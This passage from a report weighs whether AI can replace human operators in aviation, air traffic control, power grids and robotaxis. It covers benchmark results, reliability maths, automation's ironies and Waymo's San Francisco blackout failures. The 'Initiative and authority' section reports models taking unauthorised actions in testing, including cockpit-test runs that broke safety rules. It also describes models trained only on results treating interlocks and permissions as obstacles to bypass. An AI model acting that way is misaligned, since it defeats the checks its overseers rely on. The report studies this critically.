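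Results have been weaker in air traffic control. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine models in the controller's role in realistic radio exchanges. The best scored 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely its wording matched a real controller's. That measure is crude, since a controller can separate two aircraft safely in more than one way, and an instruction with one wrong digit would match almost perfectly. All the models did better when the researchers supplied the true conversation so far than when each model built on its own earlier replies, which is more telling than the score. The paper concludes that language models should stay outside the control loop for now, but could draft routine messages or help with training.

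A better way to judge an AI controller is to have instructors grade its work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course that the British air traffic service NATS gives its trainees. The software controls traffic in three half-hour exercises it has not seen before, and instructors grade its safety, planning and technique much as they would a student's. To check that the instructors graded consistently, the researchers mixed recordings of human trainees with recordings of the software. So far they have tested a rule-based program and an optimisation program, but no language model. The course covers only the fundamentals and leaves out radio communication, which the simulator handles.

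*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent receives data on a power grid, runs simulations to find which equipment failures the grid could not withstand, and proposes remedies. A hidden program recalculates the physics and penalises the agent for calling a dangerous grid safe. Such checks also make grids a promising place for machine improvisation. If software checks each proposed switching plan against a good simulation before anyone carries it out, bad plans can be rejected before they cause harm. This works only while the simulation matches the real grid and there is time to run it.

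Nuclear work is at an earlier stage. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), ChatGPT interprets an operator's question about an electrically heated experimental rig, picks an analysis tool and returns a figure such as total power. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), Lee, Roy and colleagues trained a small language model for reactor control and evaluated it in a simulator. Because their model is specialised, it lacks much of the breadth that makes general-purpose models interesting as improvisers.

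### The five steps, one at a time

General-purpose models have been weak at recognising when no prepared response fits. In 2023, GPT-4 seldom noticed when a problem in the MacGyver set was unsolvable, and usually offered a solution anyway. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues showed models tools that were visibly useless, such as a cracked plunger. GPT-5 answered correctly in 37% of these cases, and people did in 90% to 94%. The small model Prismatic-7B scored 56%, higher than every larger model, but only because it answered "None" to almost everything, so recognition scores can be misleading on their own.

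In a more recent example, from the cockpit test, Qwen3.7-Max interpreted an active electrical fire warning as "likely a latched warning from the event", left over from a fire that was already out. The crew at Three Mile Island misread their level gauge in much the same way. None of these tests shows whether a model would notice halfway through a procedure that it was the wrong one for the situation.

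There is less evidence on whether models can reset a goal. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to discover a goal, which GPT-6 Astra can often do. But an operator in an emergency usually knows the goals already and must decide which to give up, as Sullenberger did when he stopped trying to save the aircraft and focused on saving the people in it. The tool and cockpit tests fix the goal before the model starts, so they don't test this choice.

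Of the steps in improvising, models are best at searching for resources, at least when someone has given them the candidates, but they are less good at looking around for themselves. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presented the object-and-part problem as 333 illustrated scenes, in which a model could ask for a closer view of any object before answering. GPT-5.4 inspected fewer than two objects per scene on average and got 19% right. When it chose the wrong object, it had inspected the right one in only 22% of cases. Inspecting more objects was not enough by itself, since Qwen3-VL-32B inspected almost five per scene and got only 24% right.

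Composing a response and checking it mentally requires knowledge of how the particular system works. Broad knowledge can often substitute for this, but it can also mislead. In 20 of the 73 cockpit tasks, several models departed from the handbook for similar reasons that sounded sensible but were wrong for that aircraft. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80% on a comparison group of 20 tasks that weaker models had found equally hard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the Cessna's standby battery off while restoring power after an electrical fire, reasoning that switching it off had been part of the fire procedure.

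A model can easily carry out a response that involves setting switches through software, and the cockpit models could read the result of each action and adjust. But in the air traffic test, the models' earlier mistakes made their later replies worse, as can happen with an AI controller trained by imitation.

Physical work is harder still. Elmoghany and colleagues asked models to draw the path a tool should follow across the first image of a task. The paths were generally reasonable for a single push or cut, but often missed the repeated movements needed for sweeping or grinding nuts. They also trained separate controllers for robot hands from the human demonstrations. Copying the human movements directly worked 14% of the time. The best method, in which the controller practised by reinforcement learning, worked 55% of the time on average across six tasks, ranging from 31% for scooping nuts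 with a scooper to 73% for stirring coffee. If choosing the tool and using it failed independently, a robot with an 80% chance of choosing correctly and a 55% chance of using the tool successfully would have a 44% chance of finishing the job. It could retry a task like stirring coffee, but perhaps not one like turning a valve on a pressurised pipe.

### From test scores to a working system

A model that usually succeeds may still be far too unreliable for an operator's job. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours for a 50% chance of success, which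 is around the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR also reports horizons for an 80% chance, which are shorter because they require greater reliability.

To see how much difference dependability makes, suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve of the kind that METR fits to its results:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For illustration, let *h* be 16 hours and the 80% horizon a fifth of that, which makes *k* about 0.86.

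| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | About 5 minutes |
| 99.8% | About 42 seconds |

In the worked example for airliners, an AI pilot that made no errors of its own would have to recover from more than 99.8% of dangerous disturbances. The last two rows of the table are not forecasts, because METR's tasks come mostly from software work, which differs from handling an emergency, and the curve is unreliable so far from the data. The table does show how models can now do whole days of skilled work but cannot yet be trusted with a minute of it.

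The simulated Cessna and Piper change state only when the model sets a control, so a model that thinks for a minute loses no height. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 13.4 turns per emergency, each with some thinking followed by one or more commands or readings. Each turn would have to take less than 16 seconds to fit that many into the 212 seconds that Flight 1549 had. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 34.7 turns, would have about six seconds for each. Faster computers will help, and developers can limit how long a model deliberates, but they would need to test it again under that limit.

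Errors are also hard to spot when the model explains them well. Yuan and colleagues examined all 557 failed runs of four models that displayed their reasoning. In 39% of them, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook and acted on it. A supervisor with a few seconds to approve the action might find the reason persuasive. The most common problem, in 54% of the failed runs, was inconsistency. Typically, the model left out a step without giving a reason, although it had carried out the same step in another run.

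This inconsistency matters for certification because approval methods rely heavily on the fact that conventional flight software normally does the same thing when given the same inputs in the same state. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 72.6% chance of success on every run of every task, it would succeed in all three runs on 38% of tasks. It did so on 53.4%, so some of its failures are consistent, and an engineer could look for their causes. But across all 12 models, 31% of model-task pairs produced both successes and failures. A regulator who watched one successful demonstration of such a task would learn little about the next attempt.

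### Reasons to expect more

The test scores partly understate what a well-designed system could do. Airlines don't expect pilots to recall every emergency procedure from memory, and the obvious first improvement to an AI second pilot is to give the model the handbook. This should help most where general knowledge about aircraft is wrong for the particular aircraft. Engineers can also compare answers from several copies of a model, which would catch errors that vary between copies but not errors they all make.

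Models have some advantages over people. They do not tire or get startled. On Flight 1549, a model that diagnosed the failure in five seconds, instead of the 35 that investigators allowed a human crew, would have had more airports within reach. Models' breadth of knowledge also helps. Even in 2023, GPT-4 did better than human participants on problems in specialised areas such as gardening, farming and fishing, where few of the participants would have had much experience.

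Training can also improve improvisation directly. Qian and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on examples of both sound searches and tempting wrong ones, built from 868 illustrated tasks. Its score on the separate test scenes rose from 16% to 42%, well above the untrained models, and it needed a third as many turns. The training and test tasks were built from the same database, so the model may partly have learned how the people who made that database think about objects. Still, the weakness is unlikely to be permanent if so little training can reduce it.

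Fast progress is the strongest argument on this side. The claim that models could not learn unfamiliar games was true when ARC Prize published its first results in early 2026, but it was badly out of date six months later. Planning to keep operators for decades because of what today's models get wrong is therefore risky. The record does not settle whether rare failures will decline as fast as average scores rise. Raising a test score from 0.5% to 62.7% is a different achievement from raising reliability in service from 99% to 99.99%, and operators of dangerous systems need the latter.

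### Initiative and authority

A model that becomes better at finding unplanned actions will also find more unwanted ones. Improvisation requires judging which rules the situation justifies breaking and which equipment to leave alone. Masuda exercised that judgement at Fukushima Daini when he left Unit 3 alone, whereas the workers at Tokaimura took their shortcut without it.

The risk comes from how developers train models to complete tasks. If training rewards only the result, a resourceful model will treat an interlock or a missing permission as an obstacle and look for ways around it. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions during testing.

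The cockpit test offers some narrow reassurance. Of the 2,628 runs, 296 broke a safety rule, and only 20 of those achieved all the goals of the task, so most violations accompanied poor work rather than successful shortcuts. In an emergency that called for improvisation, some forbidden actions would help, so an operator might be right to take one, but for the same reason a model might take one that it should not.

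Engineers can restrict a model to an approved list of commands, which rules out most novel actions. They can also let it propose actions that aren't on the list and require a person to approve them, but this works only if someone is available and has time to understand the proposal. Or they can try to train the model to judge how far an emergency justifies breaking a rule, as American law expects a captain to do. Developers would then need many examples of emergencies in which experienced operators agree on how much deviation was enough, including some in which the right decision was to follow the rule and accept a worse result.

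## Keeping humans as standby or remote backup

Keeping a human on standby is meant to preserve what operators contribute while software does the routine work. That person approves the machine's unusual proposals or takes over when it fails, and so has to be available, alert and still good at the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this is harder than it looks. She was writing mainly about process plants, but her argument applies to any system that a human is supposed to rescue.

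### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who see operators as unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as they can. They leave the operators whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operators' job is therefore an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the people who do them.

A human kept as backup usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill with the controls, which fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may do the same. That makes it hard to tell whether the output is swinging because of a fault or because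 of the operator's own corrections.

Operators also need to understand the plant to devise a new response. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they gain this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

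Finally, a decision depends on knowing what the plant is doing at that moment, and people build up this knowledge by controlling the process rather than only monitoring it.

Automation tends to hand over control when something unusual is wrong, so the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But a standby operator is out of practice and suddenly busy. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

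Automation can make a system safer overall even if it leaves operators less able to take over. The rate of accidents from failed takeovers is *f* × *p*, where *f* is how often the operator has to take over and *p* is the chance that the takeover fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's operator has to take over once in 1,000 hours and, being well practised, fails 5% of the time. That gives one accident in 20,000 hours. With better software, the operator might have to take over only once in 10,000 hours but, being out of practice, fail 20% of the time. That gives one accident in 50,000 hours. If takeovers were needed less than one-twentieth as often as with the original software, the plant would be safer even if every takeover failed.

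But a company can't assume that *p* will stay at 5% when *f* falls. If it combines the new software's failure rate with the old operators' success rate, it will predict one accident in 200,000 hours when the actual rate is four times as high.

### Watching and taking over

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

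Even an alert operator can't check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the software to decide faster than a person and take more into account. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a pipe is slowly blocking, and the controller opens a valve a little further every hour to keep the flow constant. The flow gauge reads normal until the valve is fully open. Then the flow drops, and the operator takes over a plant that has been deteriorating all day. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for such unusual movements and to fail obviously instead of gradually.

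When the alarm sounds, the operator has to find out what state the system is in, choose a response and carry it out. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency leaves no time for that. The 35 seconds that investigators allowed on Flight 1549 were for pilots already at the controls. Someone who had been doing something else would probably need longer.

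A standby operator's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly failures develop. Bainbridge thought a plant should shut itself down automatically if shutting down is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds also need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought.

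The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over from the autopilot just as the plane became harder to fly. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. In an area of storms, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic throttle, which relied on those readings, disconnected. The flight computers also left their normal mode, so the crew lost the stall protection that Captain Sullenberger had on Flight 1549.

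The aircraft was still flyable, and the crew could have held its attitude and engine power roughly steady until the speed readings returned about a minute later. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It then fell with its nose still high, and the pilots did not work out why.

The stall warning may have confused them further. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot eased the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he could not make sense of the situation either. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

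A procedure for unreliable airspeed already existed, so the crew did not need to improvise. They needed to recognise the failure and fly by hand at cruising altitude, where an aircraft is more sensitive to its controls and airline pilots rarely fly without the autopilot. The accident can also support the case for more automation, since software could have held the attitude and power steady instead of handing control to the crew. Other crews had already reported iced probes, so designers could have prepared a fallback for this failure.

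### Skills that fade

A single accident can't show how common the loss of skill is. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported on experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of examinations than they had before it was introduced. The study compared two periods, not randomly chosen groups, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the difference. But these doctors were still examining patients themselves, which gave them much more practice than a standby operator gets.

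Air traffic controllers report similar problems. Cindy Hendrikse, who worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Britain, the rest of Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for her doctorate. In an article on allAfrica, she lists complacency, overreliance on automation and declining manual skills among the main findings. Controllers also told her that their workload rose when automation failed. She warns that a failure may come when controllers no longer have the experience to work "procedurally", keeping aircraft apart by their reported positions and times instead of by radar.

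The controllers judged their own skills, and Hendrikse gives no percentages, so we can't know from the survey how much ability they had lost. She began the research after South Africa reported 69% more general aviation accidents and 77% more incidents in 2021–22 than in the previous year. That rise is weak evidence against automation because general aviation is largely private flying, and flying was then recovering from the pandemic.

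Her most worrying finding may be that no participant knew how their own organisation was already using AI, because people can't watch for failures in a system they don't know is there. Most also said that their automated systems did not work together, and that they got round the limitations with manual interventions or temporary, nonstandard procedures. Some of these workarounds led to aircraft coming closer together than they should have. Controllers were therefore still adapting to gaps in the system, some of which were now in the automation itself.

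### Remote helpers

Driverless vehicle companies avoid part of the attention problem by not assigning anyone to watch a particular car. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of agents. Software assigns the question to an agent trained for that type of question, who replies and returns to the pool. Agents may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car continues to drive itself and does not have to follow the suggestion.

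Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Besides advising, Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the US, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. Half the agents work in the Philippines. Once the agent has looked and replied, the whole exchange has taken seconds on average, and the car has usually resolved the question itself before the answer arrives. Waymo doesn't expect its agents to prevent an imminent collision, and they can help only when the car has time to ask.

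Remote agents' advice can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject a suggestion that conflicts with its sensor data, but it requests help when its interpretation of that data is uncertain.

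Public information about staffing is limited. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. The most useful figures are still those Waymo gave in February 2026, 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles, although the company treats its actual ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential. Waymo has since expanded from six cities to more than 12, so the ratio may have changed.

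### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of agents who are busy at any time is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and each request takes an agent one minute.

| Conditions | Requests per car | Agents busy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | One every two hours | 1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60 = about 8 |
| Widespread disruption | 20 an hour | 1,000 × 20 × 1/60 = about 333 |

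The company would want more than eight agents, because requests sometimes arrive close together. With 14 on duty, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than a second, so the service would seem generously staffed.

During the disruption, those 14 agents could answer 840 requests an hour, enough for 42 cars that each ask 20 times an hour. If every car stops until it gets an answer, only about 42 of the 1,000 will be moving at any moment. A typical car will wait more than an hour for every three minutes it drives.

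A bigger fleet does not solve this. It needs fewer agents per car in ordinary conditions, because unrelated requests average out. With 10,000 cars, about 83 agents would be busy on an ordinary day, and a margin similar to the smaller fleet's would bring the number on duty to about 102, or ten per 1,000 cars instead of 14. But requests with a common cause arrive together, and in the same disruption the larger fleet would need 3,333 agents. A company that staffs more efficiently for ordinary days has less spare capacity for an event that affects every car.

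Cars with human drivers do not have this problem, because every additional car brings another person who can decide what to do.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car could also ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and it would wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

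Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission can be combined with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about noon | Some traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty at first |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation behind the power cut and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
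| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
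| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after more than 96% of those stops the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It appears to have counted every stop as a separate car when it stated that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

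Waymo points out that ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic driving also caused some of the stops, so we can't attribute them all to the confirmation requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The learned controller could evidently handle most of them, and the human backup Waymo had added for safety became the bottleneck.

City dispatchers trying to clear the streets also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already overloaded, with 3,978 emergency calls that day instead of the usual 2,785, although most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The fire department had 58% more calls than average.

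The SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Waymo knew of two times when emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city's records are probably incomplete because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The SFMTA also admits it is hard to separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

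A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so somebody might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if remote agents handle each car separately. An agent helping one car may not know that the car behind it is blocking an ambulance.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in questions from its cars about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need to ask less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each vehicle, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

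Reducing the number of questions is much cheaper than hiring hundreds of agents for a rare event, but it removes a check that Waymo once considered necessary. The 7,000 successful crossings are reasonable evidence that the cars no longer need that check at most junctions. However, the change addresses only dark traffic lights, and the next disruption may be of another kind.

In the next incident, on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttles. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, Waymo blamed unplanned road closures for part of the congestion. Several cars ran out of battery power and had to wait for a tow truck. It is unclear how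 much a shortage of remote staff contributed, but knowing about dark traffic lights would not have helped.

### Making backup work

The simplest remedy is regular practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators may have been protecting their skill as well as relieving boredom, since an operator without that skill has a job Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible".

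Manual operation brings back some of the human errors that automation was meant to remove, so it makes most sense in easy conditions, such as a clear day with little traffic. This practice maintains ordinary handling skills but does less to prepare operators to diagnose rare faults. It can't help remote agents whose job never includes driving.

Simulators let people practise rare events safely. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but a trainer can present a fault that the trainee has never seen, without warning, and teach general ways of working through it. Trainees who only rehearse a list of known emergencies learn to recognise the exercise. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions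 and then rely on them "to provide intelligence" when the instructions run out.

Drills test the whole organisation as well as individual skill. A chemical plant could switch off its AI, leave the independent shutdown systems on, and measure how long staff take to stabilise the process. It might allow them 30 minutes, then require them to run the plant without AI for up to 72 hours. Managers would find out whether newer staff know the normal settings, whether neighbouring units can still coordinate, and who has the authority to switch the AI off. The plant would lose some production, but without the drill, managers would discover the same weaknesses during a real failure. Staff usually know when a drill is coming, so they will perform somewhat better than in a real emergency.

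A driverless taxi company could test its remote staff in a similar way by sending them recorded requests at 40 times the normal rate, as in the worked example. The SFMTA has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, tabletop exercises and, where cities request them, exercises on the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if, after the blackout, they did not require companies to prove that they could handle an earthquake.

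If staff can't keep up, a company can reduce demand. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service, call in more people or transfer work to another centre. In the worked example, the fleet would have to be cut from 1,000 cars to 42. The company would also have to start removing cars early, because a car waiting in a blocked street can't get out of the way. Waymo suspended its service about an hour after requests surged, and many cars were already stuck by then.

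The most thorough remedy is to have people share the work with the computer instead of just monitoring it. Bainbridge favoured more research on computers that advise operators, catch their mistakes or take over some tasks when they are busy. In the studies she reviewed, the benefit depended on the task and on how the work was divided. In one experiment, people controlled a simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. In another, an autopilot helped pilots plan further ahead when their aircraft had a fault, but they planned less when the difficulty was in the conditions outside. In a third, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision and then had to check the computer's answer.

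Operators who share the work with an AI controller keep their knowledge of the system current, as airline dispatchers do when they use a planning tool but make the decisions themselves. The airline still pays for each dispatcher's whole shift, so it saves much less than a company that keeps one person as backup for dozens of vehicles.

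## How to show that a replacement is as safe

A company that removes its operators has to prove that its software can manage without them, which an airline doesn't have to do if its dispatchers still make the decisions. The usual standard is an equivalent level of safety, which means the new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

People apply this standard in two ways. Suppose an operation runs into several kinds of situation. Let *f*ᵢ be how often situations of kind *i* occur, and *p*ᵢ the chance that one ends in an accident.

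Overall test: the sum of all *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ is no higher after the replacement than before

Situation-by-situation test: every *p*ᵢ is no higher after the replacement than before

A system that passes the second test also passes the first, provided that dangerous situations don't become more common, but passing the first doesn't guarantee passing the second. For example, a driverless car that prevents many collisions at junctions but copes with floods worse than a human driver could pass overall and still fail on floods.

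Both tests can miss the loss of rare improvisation. Operators improvise on so few journeys that the loss may not show up in the overall accident rate for years, and the situations that call for improvisation are the ones most likely to be missing from a list.

### The rule of three

The most direct evidence for the overall test is an accident record. Suppose a system completes *n* flights without an accident, and its true accident rate is *p* per flight. If flights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after *n* flights without an accident,

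95% upper bound on the accident rate ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system completes n flights without a fatal accident, we can be 95% confident that its fatal accident rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Passenger jets have about 2 fatal accidents in 10 million flights, so a replacement would need 3 ÷ 0.0000002 = 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse. The world's airlines fly that many in less than five months, but a new system would start on a few aircraft. Even a hundred aircraft, each making four flights a day, would take about 103 years.

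Even a system that deserves to pass may well fail.

| True accident rate of the replacement | Chance of 15 million flights without an accident |
|---|---|
| Same as today's crews | 5% |
| Half as high | 22% |
| One-tenth as high | 74% |

A single accident raises the requirement to about 24 million flights. The flight record also applies only to the software that was in use, so after a major update, the company would need another argument for counting the earlier flights.

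*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that the amount of accident-free operation needed to prove that an accident rate is tolerable is commonly considered unaffordable. Companies instead rely on what the paper calls "confidence bootstrapping", in which they start on a small scale and use each period of safe operation to justify a larger one. Driverless taxis grew this way. The approach limits how many people are exposed to an unproven system, but the first passengers still accept a risk that nobody has measured.

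### Situations missing from the list

Simulators save time by skipping uneventful flights. In the worked example for airliners, an AI pilot that made no errors of its own had to recover from more than 99.8% of dangerous disturbances. By the rule of three, 1,500 recoveries in a row would show this, and software can simulate that many quite easily.

The result holds only if the simulated disturbances are representative of those that occur in service. The simulated disturbances come from a list that people write, which can't include situations nobody has foreseen. Even a perfect score on the list therefore leaves *p*ᵢ unknown for every situation missing from it.

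Engineers can estimate how often disturbances of a kind missing from the logs will occur. If an airline has logged *n* disturbances, and *m* of them were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about *m* / *n* (the Good–Turing estimate). With 10,000 logged disturbances and 50 one-offs, about one in 200 future disturbances would be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the airline divides its categories, and it doesn't measure how well the AI pilot would handle the new ones.

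Test designers can also generate situations instead of listing them all by hand. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios, which is a good reason to have outsiders test such systems before public use. But testers can't tell from the unknown hazards they find how many are left.

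An airline that replaced its pilots with AI would be slow to learn from its own flights what it had lost in improvisation. Well-known rescues by airline crews happen about once every two years worldwide. An airline with 1% of the world's flights would expect one such rescue in 200 years, or one in 20 years if the true rate were ten times higher. It could therefore operate safely for decades without its managers learning anything about this part of the risk.

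### One pilot instead of two

A European study has applied the equivalence test to smaller crews. European rules require two pilots on large airliners, and manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) whether one pilot could sometimes be enough. EASA commissioned the study, and NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, led it with partners including DLR, its German counterpart.

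The study covered two concepts. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, so that a long-haul flight needs fewer pilots. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from take-off to landing with no second pilot on board.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the first concept. They first described how two pilots manage each kind of event, such as a fire, a fuel leak or an unexpected change of altitude, then asked what would change if only one were at the controls. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. For the experiments, they assumed that the second pilot would be away from the controls for 150 minutes.

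The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep. In an earlier simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot had become subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

The resting pilot can't take over immediately either. Earlier research suggests that people may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person stays usefully conscious for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

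A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the second pilot came back. Having to stay strapped in is another difficulty for a lone pilot, because healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between toilet breaks.

Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest period as without one. However, few crews took part, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

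Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalence "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not estimate an accident rate, so this is a weaker claim than that smaller crews would cause more accidents. They used current cockpits as the reference because the manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot. *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert, 2025) reports that EASA now wants the industry to first develop the new cockpit technology and prove its benefit in normal two-pilot flying.

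The study examined removing one of two pilots, not replacing both with an AI system. Full replacement would eliminate several of the main hazards, because software doesn't sleep, faint or need the toilet. Something would still have to catch errors, and somebody would still have to handle unforeseen events.

The companion report on single-pilot flights, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), comes closer to the question of full replacement. It cites American data from the 1980s on 51 scheduled airline flights in which one pilot became incapacitated and the other landed safely every time. Rutten and colleagues reason that without a second pilot, the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land by itself. They argue that the remaining pilot would then add value mainly by making decisions when something unforeseen happened,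 after hours of doing very little. They also state that current automation cannot fully replicate a pilot's decisions in an emergency. They base this judgement on the literature, and nobody in the project tested an AI pilot.

### Unions and manufacturers

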